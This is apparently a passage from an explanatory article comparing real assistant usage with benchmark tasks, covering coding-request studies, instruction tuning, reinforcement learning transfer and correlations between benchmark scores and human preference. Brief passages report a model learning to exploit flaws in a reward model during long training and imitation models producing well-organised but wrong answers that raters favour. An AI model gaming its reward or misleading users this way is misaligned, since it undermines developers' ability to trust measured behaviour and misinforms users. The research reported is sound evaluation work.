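The mix of requests can also shift within months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to students' winter holidays and partly to new, more casual users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, individual users had tried twice as many kinds of task as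 in their first four weeks.

The companies choose what to publish about their own products, so outside records are useful. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. They came from the adults among 73,852 people in the United States who volunteered a year of their conversations. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, with one conversation in ten, ahead of work and making images. The volunteers may differ from other users, but they didn't select individual conversations to share, as people on ShareGPT could.

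OpenAI has no main category for health, so it could class a question about a sore knee as practical guidance or information-seeking. Anthropic could class the same question as an explanation, and Rutgers could class it as health. None of these labels shows how difficult the question was or how much harm a wrong answer could do. Finer labels help a little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced data on 165 work activities, but a label such as "analysing business data" could still cover both adding up a column and deciding whether to close a shop.

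### How open-ended requests differ from test items

Benchmark designers can't match what people ask assistants just by adding more items on travel and health, because many real requests have a form that is hard to turn into a test item.

One user in the 2023 conversations wanted logo ideas for a company called StartUpScout. The user liked a playful cartoon scout, asked for more ideas of that kind, then chose a scout with binoculars walking towards a futuristic city and asked for more detail. As with the drive to Nice, many answers would have been acceptable. The user didn't fully know what they wanted until they saw some suggestions. A test item with fixed wording can't include the user's reaction, because that depends on what the model suggested first.

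In Claude's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. If the model writes for the wrong audience in round two, the user may spend several more rounds correcting it. A benchmark that scores a single answer doesn't measure how much extra work a mistake causes or how well the model recovers from it.

The best answer to other requests depends on the user's circumstances. Another person in the 2023 collection described a father who insulted them and had threatened to throw them out. They needed money, but working in his pub was too much for them because of their autism. They asked whether they should be concerned, given that other people had been through worse. A good answer for someone with savings and a friend's spare room might be a bad one for this person. Experienced social workers might disagree about what to recommend,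 so a benchmark designer couldn't settle the matter by having one write a reference answer.

The user may also be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Someone who asks for a shorter version of their own email can read the result and see if anything is missing. A student who asks why a negative times a negative is positive can't easily spot a false explanation, because they don't yet understand the rule. Tutoring and health are both large parts of ordinary use, and a confident mistake in either may go unnoticed. In GSM8K, by contrast, the marking program has the correct number for every problem.

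As a rough measure of how much a request leaves open, Anthropic uses a classifier that rates how far Claude can decide things for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and question answering get the lowest ratings, while apps, games and presentations get the highest. Researchers have had benchmarks longest for the least open kinds of request, probably because a program can mark the answers.

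### Missing detail in coding requests

People leave things out of their requests. The parent driving to Nice didn't mention the car's range or a budget, and either could change the route. Coding is a good area for measuring the effect of such gaps, because automated tests can check the finished code however the request was worded.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares real requests to coding agents with two versions of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark built from problem reports in public software projects. In SWE-bench, the model receives a report and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The real requests come from SWE-chat, a collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. The team took the first message of each session and removed small talk, text from other tools and anything else that wasn't a task in the user's own words, which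 left 718 requests.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the information in each request by type. A bug report, for instance, can describe the failure, the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the failure and the software environment. In 88% of the real requests, users gave only the problem, or the problem and some context such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the 1,229 benchmark items had so little detail. Kim and colleagues illustrate this kind of request with "Server crashes on empty input, fix it."

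They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, leaving the underlying code and tests unchanged. They ran seven models three times on each version. Every model did worse on the realistic version, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, fell from 53.9% of tasks solved to 45.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 42.1% to 36.7%.

To find the cause, the team removed one kind of information at a time and tested four of the models again:

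- A casual style made no reliable difference as long as all the information was still there.
- For bug fixes, removing the steps to reproduce the failure and the details of the environment had no consistent effect.
- Removing the desired behaviour lowered the success rate on bug fixes by 8 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for all four models.
- For new features, removing the user's reason for wanting the feature cost 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one model.

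Length alone explains little of the difference between real requests and benchmark prompts. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 of the shortest conventional benchmark in the comparison. A user can paste in a long error message without saying what the program should have done.

The 6.4-point drop may overstate the harm to users. The models had to finish each task from a single message, but a real developer can answer questions or object to the first attempt, and the 88% figure covers only the opening message of a session. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models available in August 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what a user wants. On the other hand, a single-message test gives no credit for a sensible question about what should happen when the input is empty.

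### Skills that benchmarks leave out

Asking for missing information seems to be rare in benchmarks generally. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for such omissions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a program that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one concept and has a short label in words. They ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and calculated how strongly each concept responded:

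coverage of concept c in benchmark b = (total response of c to b's items) ÷ (mean of this total over all concepts)

The division accounts for the length of the item texts and the size of the benchmark, so a coverage of 1 means the concept gets an average amount of attention. The team averaged coverage over the ten benchmarks and called a concept missing if the result was below e^(−5), about 0.007. They found 314 missing concepts, around 1% of the total, including the assistant explaining why it needs more information and the assistant explaining its limitations. English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts.

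An assistant that never admitted its limits could therefore do well on these ten benchmarks. But the method only finds concepts that the small model already represents, and its labels for them can be imprecise. It also measures the text that goes into the model rather than its answers, and exam questions rarely contain an assistant talking about itself. A model might still ask for more information when it answers, but it would get no credit for that on these benchmarks, because they include school maths, logic puzzles and factual questions, most of which already contain everything needed for an answer.

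Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started from use instead. They grouped work tasks from a survey of Danish workers into six capabilities, then checked the groups against Anthropic's data on more than four million Claude prompts. The 100 most common tasks in those data covered just over half of the prompts. Weighted by use, the capabilities were relevant to the following shares of these 100 tasks:

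| Capability | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Write efficient code |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | Check an email for tone and clarity |
| Generation | 25.5% | Write an "About us" page for a bakery |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | Condense the arguments on several web pages |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Find the price of mangoes in Australia |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | Convert references from Chicago to APA style |

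The shares add up to far more than 100% because one task can need several capabilities. Fixing a program, for example, involves both technical assistance and reviewing work.

Miller and Tang found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or data structuring, and only weak coverage of summarisation and generation. For summarisation, they preferred a benchmark that scores how well a model retrieves planted details from long artificial texts. Retrieval is useful, but a manager who wants a two-paragraph summary of a report also needs the model to decide what to leave out.

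The 58.9% for reviewing work is less reliable than it looks. Miller and Tang assigned capabilities to occupational tasks by imagining what a user might type rather than reading actual prompts. They count tasks such as "modify existing software to correct errors" as reviewing work, and coding benchmarks test something similar. Their search also dates from 2025, and general test suites have since added more knowledge work. Still, it is odd that checking someone's draft, a common request, had no standard test of its own.

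### Weighting a gain by how often people need it

A new model can improve on benchmark tasks and get worse at something else. Its effect on users as a whole then depends on how much of their use falls into each category:

net change = sum of (share of use × change in usefulness)

Suppose a developer trains a new version of an assistant to do better on a benchmark. All the figures here are invented:

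| Kind of request | Share of use | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the benchmark | 20% | +10 points | +2.0 |
| Open-ended | 60% | −3 points | −1.8 |
| Other | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| All use | 100% | | +0.2 |

The benchmark would show a gain of 10 points, but the average user would gain only 0.2. If the loss on open-ended requests were 4 points instead of 3, the average user would lose 0.4. A change in what people ask can have the same effect. If 15% of use were similar to the benchmark and 65% were open-ended, the original 10-point gain and 3-point loss would produce a net loss of 0.45. Usage records show shifts of this size within a few months.

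The net gain is larger if skills carry over from benchmark-like requests to other kinds. If the same training had improved open-ended answers by just 1 point, the net gain would be 2.6 points, most of it still from the benchmark-like requests. If answers to every kind of request improved equally, the share of each kind wouldn't affect the net gain.

Usage records show only each task's share of use, and that share depends on what is counted. If one conversation about a blog post takes 13 messages and 13 separate conversations each contain a one-message translation request, the two tasks have equal shares when counting messages, as OpenAI does. Translation makes up 93% of the total when counting conversations, as Anthropic does. Neither count measures importance, though one question about whether chest pain needs an ambulance may matter more than a hundred requests for a birthday poem.

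### Old tasks in a new form

Many requests to chat assistants closely resemble old benchmark tasks. Chatterji and colleagues report, in a passage reproduced by National Review, that about two-thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to change text the user has supplied, for instance by editing, critiquing, translating or summarising it. About a third ask for new text. Writing made up 28.1% of all messages, so requests to change supplied text made up roughly 19%.

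Seeking information added another 21%, and much of that is question answering. So around 40% of messages in that study at least loosely resembled tasks that researchers had tested for years. If the two-thirds figure still held in September 2026, when writing was down to 21%, the equivalent share would be about a third. That is less than the benchmarks' emphasis on these tasks would suggest, but still substantial.

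Translation made up 4.5% of messages in the 2025 study. With over 2.5 billion messages sent daily, that would be more than 100 million a day. Someone translating a letter to a landlord needs the rent and dates to be right, and translation benchmarks test that kind of accuracy. The person may also want the letter to sound firm without causing offence, which a comparison with one reference text would hardly measure. A high translation score is still probably decent evidence that the model can help with the letter.

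Editing requests are less like the tasks in the old tests. A user who pastes in a job application and asks for a shorter version wants a kind of summary that keeps the achievements most relevant to the employer. XSum's one-sentence reference summaries would be no use as a model for this. But both tasks require shortening a text without adding false claims, and a model that invents facts when summarizing a news story about a plane crash might well invent a qualification for the applicant.

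### Whether skills carry over

Benchmark scores can predict how well a model does the tasks people ask for, even if the benchmark contains tasks that nobody asks for. A driving test doesn't follow each learner's future route to work, but a learner who fails to notice cyclists during the test will probably fail to notice them elsewhere. A benchmark that closely resembles real requests may still predict little if its scoring is poor.

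*RealSWE* provides a small check on this because it reports both kinds of score for the same seven models. The conventional benchmark overstated how well all seven performed, but it ranked them well. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on both versions, and the bottom three models kept their places. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second, overtaking two models that had led it by at most one point. Of the 21 pairs of models, 19 stayed in the same order, so Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.81. A developer choosing from the original scores would have picked the right model, but would have expected it to solve 8 more tasks in every hundred than it did.

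But the two versions had the same bugs, code and tests, so strong agreement is unsurprising. A coding benchmark has much less in common with a request for advice about a hostile father, and counting requests can't show whether skill at one carries over to the other. To find out, researchers have to change what a model learns and see which of its answers improve.

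## What happens when a model is trained on benchmark tasks

Training experiments can separate the effect of training on benchmark tasks from the effect of model size, which correlations across models can't do. Researchers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. They train copies of it on different data and give every copy the same open-ended requests. The copies start out identical, so differences in their answers come from the training.

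These experiments cover only one way of raising a score, training on similar tasks. A developer can also raise scores by building a better base model, which may well have wider effects.

### GPT-3 trained on research tasks or customers' prompts

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained two copies of the largest version of GPT-3, one on FLAN and the other on T0. Both are collections of research datasets with a written instruction added to each task. Each copy was trained on about a million examples.

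Other copies learned from prompts like those that customers typed into OpenAI's Playground. About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and one copy learned to imitate them. The training data for this step had about 13,000 prompts. The model that OpenAI called InstructGPT began as this copy and then had two further steps of training:

1. Labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
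2. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts, and the training program adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This kind of training by trial and reward is reinforcement learning.

Labelers then compared how the models answered prompts from other customers. The FLAN and T0 copies did better than plain GPT-3, so training on research tasks helped with real requests. But training on a million examples helped only about as much as giving plain GPT-3 a few well-chosen examples before the request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for such examples, and the comparison used the better set.

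Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 copies as slightly worse than the copy trained on labelers' answers. That seems to understate the gap, because labelers preferred the FLAN copy's answer in only 29.8% of comparisons with that copy, and the T0 copy's in only 26.8%. Both did even worse against InstructGPT, which labelers preferred to the FLAN copy 78% of the time and to the T0 copy 79% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points.

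The 78% and 79% figures don't isolate the effect of the training data, because InstructGPT also had reinforcement learning and the other two didn't. The comparison with the copy trained on labelers' answers is cleaner, because all three of those copies learned by imitating given answers. Training on about 13,000 prompts answered by labelers worked better than training on a million research examples. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is because research datasets contain little of the open-ended writing and brainstorming that customers mostly wanted, and because their requests are less varied than those of real users.

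### Training and testing on prompts from the same source

The training and test prompts came from different customers, but both sets were collected from the same web page, where customers had submitted prompts to earlier InstructGPT models. InstructGPT was therefore trained on prompts much like those in the test. To address this, Ouyang and colleagues also tested it on prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, and its lead over GPT-3 hardly changed. However, they report the FLAN and T0 comparison only for the InstructGPT prompts.

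This matters little to a developer whose future users will make similar requests, since training on past requests then makes sense. It matters more for the general claim that research tasks are poor training for an assistant. A fairer test of that claim would use requests from a source that none of the copies had trained on.

Another worry is that InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of its 40 labelers. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired new labelers who had produced none of the training data. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers had. The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

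So InstructGPT's answers probably appealed to people beyond the labelers who helped train it. But the new labelers came from the same contracting firms and judged the same kinds of prompts, so their ratings can't show whether people from elsewhere, or with other kinds of requests, would also prefer its answers. They also hadn't written the prompts. A labeler who reads someone else's request for a business plan has to guess what that person wanted, and never finds out whether the plan worked.

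### The alignment tax

As labelers' preference for the model rose, its scores on several benchmarks fell below GPT-3's. These included tests of answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", meaning ability lost in making the model behave as people want.

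They reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The training program then maximised the following quantity:

objective = average of [reward − β × log(p_new ÷ p_start)] + γ × average of log p_new(original text)

The reward is the reward model's score for an answer. p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and p_start is the probability that the copy trained on labelers' answers gives to the same text. The β term penalises the model for drifting from that copy, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. β and γ set the strength of each term.

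When γ was zero, benchmark scores fell by the full amount. A suitable γ reduced these drops on every affected benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while labelers' preferences changed little. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β instead reduced the reward a lot and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

A model's preference and benchmark scores can therefore move in opposite directions. But most of the loss in reading comprehension was avoidable while still making the model a better assistant.

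### Why almost any instruction tuning beats none

Chung and colleagues at Google got a better result from task collections in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). They trained PaLM, Google's base model, on a large collection of research tasks with instructions. On open-ended requests, human raters preferred the further-trained model's answers to the original PaLM's.

This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, because the FLAN and T0 copies also beat their base model. A base model is very easy to beat. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as if continuing a list, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. Training on research tasks with instructions can teach a model to answer an instruction, which helps with nearly every request.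 Chung and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the same amount of training on real requests would have helped more.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, compared the effects of several kinds of training data on the same base model, Meta's LLaMA 13B. They measured factual knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and mathematics with GSM8K. For open-ended requests they used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model. The table shows four of their twelve datasets and gives answer lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

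| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval wins | Average answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 14.5% | not tested | |
| Flan V2 (research tasks) | 50.6% | 20.0% | 3.2% | 31 tokens |
| CoT (research tasks with written reasoning) | 44.2% | 40.0% | 6.0% | 53 tokens |
| Open Assistant (conversations written by people) | 43.3% | 15.0% | 58.1% | 213 tokens |
| ShareGPT (users' chats with assistants) | 49.3% | 27.0% | 70.5% | 358 tokens |

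Of the twelve datasets, training on Flan V2 produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest score on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to judge models' answers.

Part of the difference is probably due to length. The Flan V2 copy had learned from very short answers, and across the models, AlpacaEval wins correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. A travel plan needs more than 31 tokens, so brevity can be a fault, but GPT-4 may also favour long answers that aren't better. Wang and colleagues also had 18 researchers and students judge some of the models. A small model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers had more AlpacaEval wins than a model nine times its size trained only on data made by people. But the human judges marked more of the larger model's answers as acceptable.

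The ShareGPT answers also came from stronger models, so the copy trained on them had better answers to learn from as well as more realistic requests. Open Assistant is a useful check because people wrote its answers. The copy trained on it still had a 58.1% win rate, while its MMLU score was only one point above the base model's.

### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small base models on people's conversations with ChatGPT. This improved people's ratings of the models' answers but not the models' benchmark scores. About 70 crowdworkers compared the best model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the model's answers as equal or better.

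The imitation models did no better than their base models on MMLU, factual questions or small programming tasks, and sometimes did worse. Training on more conversations didn't help. In one example, a user asks how actor-critic, a machine-learning method, improves on another called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong. A crowdworker who doesn't know the subject would have trouble telling them apart, which is one of several problems with using preference as a measure.

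The crowdworkers' ratings made these models look better than they were, and the benchmarks were a better indication of their weaknesses. An assistant that makes up the difference between two methods isn't useful to a student, even if its answer is well organized.

In the two 2023 studies, training on ShareGPT conversations raised the MMLU score by seven points in Wang and colleagues' experiment but not at all in Gudibande and colleagues'. The difference may come from how they gave the test. Gudibande and colleagues put five solved questions before each test question, which shows even a base model what kind of answer to give. Wang and colleagues gave no examples, so their trained models may have gained partly by learning to answer in the expected form. Neither study tested this explanation.

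Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 factual questions, its accuracy on similar questions improved a lot and came close to ChatGPT's. Using a larger base model also raised the ratings and the benchmark scores.

### From mathematics to other tasks

By 2025, a common way to improve a model's reasoning was reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The model attempts many problems, and a program called a verifier rewards it when the final answer is right. Much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from this training, so it matters whether the benefits carry over to writing, advice and conversation.

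Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's worked solutions. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, solving the problems itself and receiving a reward for correct answers. Scores on MATH500, a mathematics test, rose from 60.4% to 85.0% with imitation and 87.8% with reinforcement learning.

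The two copies' scores diverged on other tasks. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, the base model scored 69.2%, the imitation copy 42.3% and the reinforcement-learning copy 70.0%. On questions asked in conversation about a passage, the base model scored 10.0%, the imitation copy 1.7% and the reinforcement-learning copy 28.2%. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 existing models.

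They also found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of the model's words less than imitation did. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, while imitation trains it to write like another model. Two models with nearly the same mathematics score can therefore differ greatly in how well they follow instructions. IFEval includes requests for letters and travel itineraries, but only checks whether the model obeyed the explicit constraints. These tests are therefore weak evidence of the quality of a model's writing, plans or advice.

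### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the quality of whole answers to open-ended requests. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each. The copies differed only in where their prompts came from and whether the reward came from a verifier or from a reward model trained on human preferences. In the table, HumanEval is a programming test. Arena-Hard uses difficult user requests, and another language model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4.

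| Training prompts | Reward from | MATH500 | HumanEval | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 65.8% |
| Questions in many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| Questions in many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 73.7% |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

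Training on mathematics more than doubled the model's win rate on open-ended requests. Training on chat requests improved its mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Much of the benefit in both cases may come from drawing out abilities the base model already had. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain in mathematics came from fewer reasoning errors, so tidier formatting can't explain most of it.

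The copy trained on chat requests still had a win rate on Arena-Hard 15 points higher than the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier. The gap was almost as large after a correction for length and formatting, but shrank to about 8 points with a different judge. A gap also appeared with a base model twice the size. As with InstructGPT, though, the chat copy's training closely resembled the test, since a reward model and a judge model are both meant to pick the answer people would like. No people judged the answers, and each request had only one turn.

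*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) argues that skills from mathematics training do not carry over well to such requests, though its figures are closer to Yin and colleagues' than this claim suggests. Bhaskar and colleagues tested an existing model that had been made by training the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with reinforcement learning. On a later version of AlpacaEval, the base model won 4.5% of comparisons, the mathematics model 35.4%, and a copy that they trained on real user requests 54.0%. On a creative-writing benchmark, the three scored 39.1, 53.2 and 54.0.

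The mathematics model was much better than its base model but still well behind on general requests. Its near tie in creative writing is surprising, but it doesn't support a firm conclusion because another team trained the model with a different recipe.

### Models that are already assistants

In both of these studies, the large gains began from a base model, which is a low starting point. A company that improves an existing assistant starts from a model that already answers requests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published scores from several stages of training one such model, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek:

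| Stage of training | AIME (competition mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2.0 wins | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59.0% to 74.0% | 50.1% to 55.8% | 77.0% to 73.2% |
| Final stage, with reasoning and general requests | 78.1% to 79.8% | 62.1% to 87.6% | 75.6% to 92.3% |

Reasoning training raised the mathematics score by 15 points, but on the two tests of open-ended requests, it raised one score slightly and lowered the other slightly. Scores on those two tests rose sharply only in the final stage, when the training included general requests and a reward model.

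Some of that final rise may reflect training towards the test. Guo and colleagues trained the reward model on another DeepSeek model's judgements, which they collected using Arena-Hard's prompt format. This problem doesn't affect the earlier stage, where a large gain in mathematics brought little improvement elsewhere. The evidence comes from only one model, but its starting point is closer than a base model to what a company has when it updates its assistant.

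OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.2 fits this pattern. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 chief executive Sam Altman said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and conceded that the model wrote less well than the older GPT-4.5. This shows that a developer can improve a model's technical skills without its writing keeping up. It doesn't show that reasoning training damaged the writing, because the two models differed in many ways.

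### When skills carry over

Skills carry over most easily between tasks that need similar abilities. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the training set contained almost no programming. Both tasks need several correct steps in a row. Replying to someone with a hostile father takes tact and a sense of what that person can manage, which a mathematics verifier doesn't reward.

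Reasoning can help with open-ended requests if the model is trained to reason about them. Bhaskar and colleagues trained two copies of an instruction-tuned Llama model on the same set of about 7,500 real user prompts, with the same reward model. One copy wrote out its reasoning before answering and won 58.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The other answered directly and won 45.6%. A meal plan has constraints to list and check, as a mathematics problem does, but the model seems to need training on such requests to reason well about them.

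Guo and colleagues note that a reliable reward is hard to build for writing, and that a model may learn to exploit flaws in a reward model if training continues for long. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Training only on open-ended tasks can also do harm. In *RLMR* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for creative writing, rewarding only writing quality raised the quality score from 6.14 to 6.35 but lowered IFEval accuracy from 83.4% to 80.4%. A model trained this way may write slightly better stories but more often miss a requested length, such as 200 words.

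Mixing the two kinds of training seems to avoid most of these losses. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat requests and used one reward model for both, the MATH500 score barely changed, at 78.6%, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 65.8% to 76.6%. Bhaskar and colleagues improved both mathematics and chat with an equal mixture.

Commercial developers often combine training on benchmark tasks with chat training, which makes their benchmark results harder to interpret. If a new assistant has a higher mathematics score and users like it better, the mathematics training may have contributed to their preference, or the chat training may be the only reason for it. The score could still help predict which assistant people will prefer, as long as developers keep improving mathematics and chat together.

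## Do models with higher benchmark scores win more human preference?

Researchers correlate finished models' benchmark scores with people's choices between the models' answers. The correlations are mostly high, and they are the best evidence that higher-scoring models are also better liked as assistants.

### Four Llama 2 models and 160 benchmark scores

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. The models had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but were otherwise built in much the same way.

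For the study's human evaluation, 2,104 paid annotators saw a Llama model's answer next to one from GPT-3.5 and marked their preference on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompts covered common uses of an assistant, such as asking how to make minestrone soup or how to sound friendlier when telling someone to stop parking in your space. The annotators judged 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns, with at least three people judging each comparison.

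The team averaged these ratings for 55 kinds of request and correlated them with 160 benchmark scores. Most of the 8,800 correlations were strongly positive. In every broad area, including writing, factual questions and recommendations, models with higher average benchmark scores also got higher ratings. Some of the best predictors were multiple-choice tests that look nothing like a chat, such as MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology.

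Some narrower categories were exceptions. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised Schaeffer and colleagues, because several of their benchmarks consist of such questions. Ratings for safety, and for prompts that try to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, fell as benchmark scores rose.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. The second idea has some support. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so a larger model could get a better safety score without being any safer.

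### How much four models can show

Two thousand annotators make each model's average rating more precise, but every correlation still has only four points. Researchers usually call a correlation statistically significant if unrelated quantities would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The smallest correlation that passes is

r_min = t ÷ √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of models and t comes from a standard table. For four models t is 4.30, so r_min is 0.95. For ten models t is 2.31 and r_min falls to 0.63. A correlation of 0.9 over four models looks impressive but doesn't pass.

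Rank correlation is a still weaker test, since even a perfect result over four models isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly and the same chance of being exact opposites, which totals 8.3%.

The exceptions are just as uncertain. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of zero over four models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.96 and 0.96, so language assistance may well follow benchmark scores as closely as everything else does. Having 8,800 correlations doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all come from the same four models.

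The models also differ mainly in size. If a benchmark score and a human rating both rise at every step from 7 to 70 billion parameters, their rank correlation is exactly 1, whatever the benchmark measures. The memory needed to run each model also rises at every step, so it would predict the ratings too, even though memory use isn't why people prefer an answer. The study shows that larger Llama 2 models did better on most tests and were better liked, but it can't show whether any benchmark predicts human ratings beyond what model size already predicts.

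Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for structure in their table of correlations using singular value decomposition. This method splits a table into a sum of simple patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. Only three singular values were above zero, which the researchers took as a sign of three underlying dimensions of performance.

But four models would normally give three patterns even if their scores were random. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each measure's average over the four models. The four numbers left over add up to zero, so the first three determine the fourth. For example, if the first three are 2, −1 and 3, the fourth has to be −4. Each benchmark and each kind of rating is therefore a point in a three-dimensional space, and a table of correlations between such points can't have more than three non-zero singular values. The relative strength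 of the patterns is more informative, and the dominant first one fits the general finding that most measures rose together.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict ratings from benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the models, used it to predict the fourth model's ratings, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The predictions were mostly close. However, the formula used about 150 benchmark scores and was fitted to only three models, so countless sets of weights would have fitted perfectly. Model size alone might have predicted the ratings about as well, since a model's rating probably lies near those of the next smaller and next larger models. The researchers also warn against reading too much into this result.

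The study provides even less evidence about summarisation and translation. More than 50 of its 160 scores are for separate subjects within MMLU, and programs marked most of the others as right or wrong. Only 11 scores use ROUGE. Eight of those come from a single test at different text lengths, two from TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts) and one from XSum. No benchmark tests translation or describing data in words. TLDR was in the group that was broadly uncorrelated with the ratings, though with four models that could easily be chance.

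### Comparisons across many models

Other researchers have compared dozens of models, usually with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark designed to match the site's ranking of models. They collected questions people had written on the web and matched each with the most similar question in an existing benchmark, where its answer was already known. This gave them 4,000 questions, of which they put 1,000 hard ones into a separate set called MixEval-Hard.

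The table gives some of their rank correlations with Arena ratings.

| Benchmark | Content | Correlation with Arena ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | Hard questions from many benchmarks | 0.96 |
| MixEval | Questions from many benchmarks | 0.93 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 0.78 |
| MATH | Harder maths | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions from Google searches | 0.37 |
| MBPP | Short programming problems | 0.28 |

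A correlation of 0.96 is remarkably high for a test with fixed answers, which doesn't measure whether readers enjoy a model's writing. Ten of 13 general benchmarks correlated above 0.5 with the votes, but only one of eight specialised benchmarks did. MBPP correlated well with another programming test (0.83), so its scores weren't just noise, but the skill they measured had little to do with most votes.

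BoolQ's questions came from real searches, yet its scores had a low correlation with human preference, so the source of a benchmark's questions is not a reliable guide to how well it predicts preference. Ni and colleagues think difficulty also matters, and easy yes/no questions do little to separate good models from weaker ones. The correlations for individual benchmarks aren't strictly comparable, though, because public leaderboards had tested a different set of models on each one.

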